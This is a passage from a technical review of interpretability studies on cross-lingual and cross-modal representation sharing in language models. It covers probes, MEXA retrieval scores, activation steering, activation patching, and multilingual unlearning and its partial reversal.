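The second coordinate encodes the meaning and the third encodes the language. The first English item has a cosine of 0.998 with its Chinese partner and about 0.80 with each of the other two items, so its partner is its nearest neighbour, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet a probe can identify the language every time from the sign of the third coordinate. That coordinate accounts for 1 percent of the variance, so a method that keeps 98 percent of the variance would drop it.

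A probe can detect a small difference if it is consistent, whereas cosine similarity depends on the size of the difference. A probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence against a semantic hub. A model also needs information about the language of the question, since it usually has to answer in that language. When Tamo and colleagues retrained the last two layers of Qwen3-32B, the model began to answer in the right language, so the middle layers must have contained information about which language that was.

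The example oversimplifies by putting the meaning in the direction with the most variance. Two directions can hardly hold the meanings of 1,012 sentences, so most of the meaning in Qwen3 is presumably in the remaining directions too, along with the information about the language. The probes tested only for the language, so they can't measure how much that information overlaps with the meaning.

An apparent jump in sharing during training may also be mostly the result of two directions coming to dominate the variance. Holmström and colleagues measured saved copies of BLOOM from different stages of training. The mixture-model score of the 1.1-billion-parameter version rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the 560-million-parameter version had no such jump. They describe this as an abrupt transition to sharing above a certain size. But the ILO of the two finished models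 is much closer, at 0.30 and 0.25, and ILO rose more gradually during training.

Later training to follow instructions had a similar effect on the smallest BLOOM model. Its mixture-model score rose from 0.21 to 0.84, and its ILO from 0.25 to 0.37. Sharing increased, but by much less than one would infer from the mixture-model score alone. The same kind of training changed both scores very little in Qwen3 and SmolLM3.

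### Retrieval and the MEXA score

Although none of the four measures is the similarity gap, a related score has been the subject of a similar test. It uses the same table of cosines but counts correct matches instead of averaging. The two can give very different results. Suppose three English sentences have these cosines with three Chinese ones, with the translations on the diagonal:

| | Chinese 1 | Chinese 2 | Chinese 3 |
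|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| English 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| English 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The translations have an average cosine of 0.63 and the other pairs 0.33, so the similarity gap is 0.30. But if we choose the most similar Chinese sentence for each English one, only the first of the three choices is correct, which is no better than guessing. The gap is still large because the first pair's high cosine makes up for the other two in the average.

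Every choice can also be correct when the gap is small. This would happen if every translation had a cosine of 0.99 and every other pair 0.98, a gap of only 0.01.

*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the retrieval score that an earlier section applied to programs. The score is the fraction of matching pairs that have the highest cosine in both their row and their column. In the table above, only the first of the three pairs meets this condition, so the score is again one third.

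Guessing succeeds less often under this stricter rule. With n sentences, a pair's cosine must be higher than 2n − 2 others, so its chance of success is 1 / (2n − 1), or one in five for three sentences. With 100 sentences the chance is one in 199, and a score of 0.05 or more would occur by luck about 16 times in 100,000.

Kargaran and colleagues wanted to estimate how well models trained mainly on English work in other languages, including those with few tests. They used nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families to compare about 100 sentences in each language with their English versions. They then checked the resulting scores against the models' accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, the largest covering reading comprehension in 116 languages.

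The average Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.90. It was 0.93 with sentences from the collection Holmström and colleagues used and 0.88 with Bible verses.

The match with ILO's 0.90 is a coincidence, since ILO's figure comes from ranking 21 models, whereas MEXA's comes from ranking languages within one model. MEXA alone is less informative for comparing models. Llama 2 had better alignment than OLMo but did about equally well in other languages, because it was weaker in English. Kargaran and colleagues therefore estimated a model's accuracy in a language by multiplying its MEXA score for that language by its accuracy in English.

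For two of the models, they also compared MEXA with raw cosine similarity as a predictor of reading comprehension:

| Correlation across languages | Gemma 1 7B | Llama 1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEXA with accuracy | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Cosine of translations with accuracy | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Cosine of translations with cosine of other pairs | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The last row explains much of the difference between the first two. When a language's sentences were close to their English translations, they were also close to unrelated English sentences, so the raw cosine mostly reflected how close the language was to English as a whole. MEXA avoids this by comparing each matched pair with mismatched pairs.

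The similarity gap would also avoid it, at least in part. Kargaran and colleagues had both averages needed to compute the gap, but they don't report how well the difference between them predicts accuracy. The gap might predict accuracy nearly as well as MEXA does, or the narrowness of the cone might make it a worse predictor.

As with ILO, much of MEXA's correlation with accuracy could come from the amount of training text in each language. In addition, two of the three tests were machine-translated, and machine translation is often worse for languages with little text. That could lower the models' accuracy in the languages with low MEXA scores and make the correlation look stronger.

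MEXA tests only for weak alignment, so two languages on opposite sides of the origin could score a perfect 1 on MEXA but 0 on ILO. Weak alignment may be enough for a model to do well on multiple-choice tests in another language, but the semantic hub hypothesis requires stronger alignment.

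## Changing hidden states to see whether the model uses the shared space

Two vectors can be similar in ways that have no effect on a model's output. Later layers multiply a hidden state by weight matrices, and a matrix can map some directions to zero. Suppose an English sentence and its Chinese translation agree in a thousand coordinates, but the layers that produce Chinese text use only the other coordinates. The cosine similarity could be high, yet changing those thousand coordinates would not affect the Chinese output. Wu and colleagues call such similarity "vestigial", meaning a by-product of training with no role in the model's behaviour.

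To test whether a model uses the shared space, researchers can take a vector from one data type and use it to change a hidden state while the model processes another. They then compare the output with what the model writes without the change. For example, a vector made from English words has an effect in Spanish if it makes the model continue a Spanish text more positively.

It might have this effect without any later layer processing it, however. Each layer adds its result to the vector that came in, so an added vector can survive to the end of the network and reach the output matrix directly. If researchers add a vector v, multiplied by a strength c, and it arrives unchanged, the log odds between two tokens a and b change by

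c v · (o_a − o_b),

where o_a and o_b are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. (This leaves out the rescaling that most models apply just before the output matrix.) Let v be the row for "Good" minus the row for "Bad". If the row for Spanish "Bueno" minus the row for "Malo" points in a similar direction, the dot product is positive and "Bueno" becomes more probable. With a dot product of 0.6 and a strength of 5, the log odds rise by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

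Wu and colleagues raise this problem, since earlier research had found that word vectors in different languages tend to line up. For sentiment and arithmetic, they therefore built their vectors from intermediate hidden states instead of rows of the output matrix. This may not help much, because their logit-lens results show that the intermediate hidden states are close to the rows for English words. An intervention is more convincing when the expected output differs from the inserted word, because the model then has to use the word to work out the output.

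### Steering the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text

The similarity between translations suggests that "Good" should make Spanish or Chinese text more positive as well as its Spanish or Chinese equivalent would. Wu and colleagues tested this with activation addition, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They ran the model on "Good" and on "Bad", subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" at layer 17, and multiplied the difference by 5. They added the result at the same layer, at the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text that the model then continued. To make the text more negative, they subtracted "Good" from "Bad" instead.

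They used 1,000 text openings in each language and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. A classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations, with higher scores for more positive text:

| Model and text | No steering | More negative, own language | More negative, English | More positive, own language | More positive, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
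| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

Steering with English words clearly worked only for making Llama-2's text more negative, although Wu and colleagues describe it as consistently successful. All eight scores moved in the intended direction, but most hardly changed. Steering made Llama-2's text more positive by at most 0.005. In Llama-3, every change was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds (0.022 to 0.032 for these scores). Even with averaging over 10 seeds, none was more than about one and a half standard errors from zero.

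The consistent order of the scores is some evidence that steering with English has an effect. If it had none, the negative, unsteered and positive scores in each row would come out in the right order one time in six, and all four rows would do so only about once in 1,300 times. A general disturbance of the model is also an unlikely explanation, since it wouldn't push sentiment up in one case and down in the other.

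Steering with a vector from the text's own language was also unreliable, so it is a poor baseline for judging English steering. The Chinese vector for "good" made Llama-3's Chinese text slightly more negative. In Llama-2, it raised sentiment far more than any other vector but damaged the text. Average perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to another language model, rose from 15 to 546, though the spread across seeds was so large that a few runs probably account for most of the increase. With the English vector, perplexity was about 14. English steering therefore damaged the text less, but the experiment can't show that it is as effective as steering in the text's own language.

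### Arithmetic and Python's "range"

Under the logit lens, English number words and numerals were about equally probable until the late layers of Llama-3. To test whether the English words affect the answer, Wu and colleagues gave the model unfinished sums such as "4=1+", which it would normally complete with "3". At the plus sign, they added the difference between the hidden states for two neighbouring English number words, aiming to make the model write "2" instead. They took these hidden states from the end of phrases such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the model is about to produce "three".

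A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strength, this happened in over 90 percent of 846 sums. Steering worked far more reliably on these sums than on sentiment.

Wu and colleagues required the "+1" to show that the intervention changes the model's reasoning and not just one word. But once the model has written "2", any model that can add would continue "4=1+2" with "+1", even without a shared space. Only the "2" depends on the inserted vector. They also intervened late, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, which has only 32 layers. With so little processing left, the vector may have acted almost directly on the output. The result does show that late in the network, the step from "three" to "two" in English also changes "3" to "2".

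The code experiment started from the finding that hidden states before a function's argument lie close to the argument's name. In Python, `range(n)` counts from 0 up to n, and `range(0, n)` does the same with the starting point written out. Wu and colleagues took all 159 calls of the short form in the MBPP programs and tried to make Llama-2 write the long form. They subtracted the output-matrix row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result to the hidden state at the opening bracket, at layer 17. At the best strength, the model wrote the long form in up to 67 percent of cases. (They left out Llama-3 because it usually writes the long form anyway.)

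The expected output is "0", and the vector for "start" doesn't obviously resemble the vector for "0". Some later layer must therefore have connected the two, which makes this better evidence of use than the change from "3" to "2". But "start" is also the argument's name in Python's documentation, so the model could have learned the connection from code alone. Because `range(0, ` is very common in Python, an unrelated vector of the same length might also make the model output "0" fairly often, and Wu and colleagues don't report such a control.

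They ran no intervention on the logical formulas. The beginning of an English sentence usually allows only one role for the next name, so there was no alternative output to steer the model towards.

### Colours and animal sounds

Chameleon had shown almost no sign of an object's name at the image patches showing that object. Wu and colleagues tested whether words could still stand in for parts of an image. They took the output-matrix row for a new colour, subtracted the row for the old colour, and replaced the hidden states of the patches in the old colour with the result. They then asked the model about the colours in the image.

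Wu and colleagues used images with two colours and changed only one of them. In an image that was half red and half green, for example, they would replace the red patches with the vector for blue and count a success only if the model named both blue and green. If the whole image had been red, the model might have answered "blue" simply because the inserted word made "blue" more probable in any answer. A general preference of that kind should also affect the answer about the green half.

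The 48 cases were made from the colors red, green, blue and black. The success rate depended on the layer at which the replacement began, and exceeded 80 percent at the best layer. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because there were so few cases and this was the best result among about 30 layers.

The replaced patches also kept the same vector in all later layers. The model writes its answer at a text position, so information about the new colour could only get there through attention. This is a stronger test than adding a vector at the position that produces the answer, because that vector can go straight to the output matrix. Even if attention only copied the word "blue" from the patches, as it would from a written list of colours, the model must read colour from image positions in a way that works for word vectors as well as for patches.

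Word vectors controlled Chameleon's answers about colour, even though the logit-lens results showed only a weak match between image patches and object names. A model can therefore use a connection between images and words even when the similarity gap is small, at least for something as simple as colour. Wu and colleagues also tried questions about flags and about where the colours were, but Chameleon could not answer them even without an intervention.

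For sound, they gave SALMONN 1,000 animal recordings and asked whether the animal in each was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the output-matrix row for another animal's name to the hidden state and subtracted the row for the real animal's name. For a dog's bark, for example, they might add the row for "duck" and subtract the row for "dog". They then measured the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

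Neither answer is an animal's name, so the model had to use learned information about the inserted animal. The share for "Yes" fell when a non-mammal replaced a mammal and rose when a mammal replaced a non-mammal, which rules out a general bias towards one answer. This is probably the best-designed of the interventions, but its effect was modest. The average share for "Yes" stayed between roughly 57 and 73 percent at every strength, so "Yes" remained more probable on average, even for mammals that the vector should have turned into non-mammals.

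### Copying hidden states between translation prompts

All these experiments add or insert a vector built from words. Activation patching instead copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether Llama-2 7B represents a word's meaning separately from its language.

They wrote prompts with five examples of single-word translations, followed by a word for the model to translate. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They ran the model on the first prompt, took the hidden state at the last position after a given layer, and put it in the same place while the model processed the second. Then they measured how probable each concept was in each language, counting all the accepted translations of a word. They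 did this for 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layers at which they copied the hidden state | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying at an early layer changes nothing, because the last position doesn't yet contain the language or the word. From layer 12, the copied hidden state specifies that the answer should be in Italian. It doesn't yet contain the concept, so later layers get that from the prompt being processed, which is about a lemon. From about layer 17, the copied state contains the concept as well.

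The middle row is the most important. The correct answer to one prompt was the Italian for "book", and the correct answer to the other was the Chinese for "lemon", but the model produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon". It must have combined the language from one prompt with the concept from the other. Dumas and colleagues point out two possible explanations. The model may represent the concept independently of any language, or it may represent "French lemon" as a unit and have a separate way of translating from French into each other language.

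To test whether the model represents a concept separately from its language, the researchers averaged the hidden states for a concept over several languages. They took these from the last token of the word that the model had to translate, and inserted the average at the corresponding position in another prompt, from a given layer onwards. They argue that if a concept and its language were inseparable, the average would be an incoherent mixture. Instead, the model translated the concept better from the average than from a single language. They found similar results in six other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The models could also write a definition of the concept from the average.

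But an average would be useful under several arrangements of the languages. In the earlier example of two clouds on opposite sides of the origin, an English item (3, 1, 0) and its Chinese partner (−3, 1, 0) have the average (0, 1, 0). The language coordinate cancels out and the meaning remains, so a model could translate from the average even though the languages are far apart. Even if the languages used strictly separate subspaces, with the English word at (1, 0) and the Chinese word at (0, 1), the average would be (0.5, 0.5), which contains both words at half strength. Later layers might be able to read either one, since both mean the same thing. The average could also work better because it removes the ambiguity of single words, such as English "bank".

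A clear gap in cosine similarity between paired and unpaired data rules out strictly separate subspaces, which the patching experiment may not do by itself. Only the patching experiment shows that later layers can use what the languages have in common. Neither result shows that the languages occupy the same region.

The order in which the output language and the concept appear in the hidden states also affects how to read a curve of similarity over layers. At layer 14, the last position of a translation prompt holds the output language but not yet the concept. Two prompts that ask for different words in Italian might therefore have more similar hidden states there than two that ask for the same word in different languages. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual questions in which Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order, with the concept appearing before the language.

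### Facts that don't cross between languages

If two languages shared one space and the model always used it, a fact learned in one language should be available in the other. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this with invented facts, which the models could not already know. They translated TOFU, a set of 4,000 English questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each language and asked each copy questions in all five. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement in meaning with the correct ones.

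The copy trained in English scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages. The other copies scored between 4 and 16 outside their own language. Yet the cosine similarity between an English question and its translation was high through most of the layers. High similarity between a question and its translation therefore doesn't mean the model can answer both.

Part of the problem was writing the answer. When Xiang and colleagues told the English-trained copy to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points for German questions and by 27 to 30 points for the others. The model could often retrieve the fact from a German question but not express it in German. Similarity in the middle layers might indicate that the model can retrieve a fact, while later layers determine whether the fact appears in the answer.

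The similarity at the end of the network also rose when the model had to answer in English. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the bottleneck is in the final layers. But hidden states near the output mostly reflect what the model is about to write, and both questions now had the same English answer. The phrase "This represents" was added in the translation experiment to avoid this effect.

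### Similarity before and after unlearning

Xiang and colleagues then trained the models to stop giving some of the facts, which researchers call unlearning. They chose two of the 200 authors and trained the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know" to the correct one, using questions in a single language. They repeated this with five different choices of authors. The table shows how much the score fell for questions in the language in which each copy had originally learned the facts:

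| Language of the facts | Score before | Unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

The Turkish copy scored only 11 on English questions, so it had little to unlearn in English, but training on those questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points (last row), over half of the total. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the English questions reach a shared space of concepts even when the model can't answer them. By contrast, unlearning in any other language left the Chinese copy's Chinese answers intact.

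Shared tokens could explain much of this pattern. The largest effects between languages are among English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet. The authors' names are probably spelled the same in all three, but not in Russian or Chinese. A model could learn to answer "I don't know" whenever a certain name appears, and this behavior would carry over to any language that spells the name the same way. Xiang and colleagues also find a strong effect of script, but they didn't test the names separately.

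Xiang and colleagues compared hidden states before and after unlearning in English. The model lost nearly all of its ability to answer the English questions. Yet the cosine similarity between an English question and its translation hardly changed in the early and middle layers, which include the supposed semantic hub, and differed only in the later layers. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the answer and leaves the knowledge in place, but they caution that similarity doesn't show whether a model retrieves or uses the same facts.

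Their study includes a baseline of unrelated questions only for the original model, before it had learned about the authors. Those questions also had high cosines, as expected from anisotropy. Without the same baseline after unlearning, the similarity gap at that point is unknown. It could have shrunk or grown while the raw cosine stayed the same.

A second analysis gave a different result. Xiang and colleagues scaled every hidden state to length 1 and plotted the states along the two directions of greatest variation. For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10. For English questions they overlapped more, but the two states for the same question were still far apart.

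Anisotropy can explain how this happens even though the cosines barely change. Suppose two unrelated questions have a cosine of 0.98. If their vectors have length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart. If a question's vectors before and after unlearning have a cosine of 0.99, the question has moved √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14, or about 70 percent of the distance between two unrelated questions.

The cosine between languages is even less sensitive if unlearning moves both languages the same way. Shifting an English question and its Chinese translation by the same small vector leaves them about as close as before. This seems to be roughly what happened, because Xiang and colleagues could undo much of the unlearning with a single direction for each layer.

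To find this direction without using the forgotten facts, they made another copy of the model unlearn different authors. They compared its hidden states with those of the model before unlearning, on English questions only. This gave a direction g of length 1 for each layer, which they subtracted from the hidden state h at the last position:

h′ = h − α‖h‖g,

where α was 0.5 for English and Chinese questions and 0.8 for the others. Applying this in three consecutive layers recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5 and 90 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Random directions recovered much less. These figures are upper estimates, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of layers on the same questions they used to measure the recovery.

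The direction came from English, but it also restored some of the answers in every other language, most of all in Chinese. The languages therefore share a direction that affects the output in each. But that direction may represent only the tendency to answer "I don't know", rather than the meaning of any question. The model can share this tendency across languages even where it doesn't share the facts.
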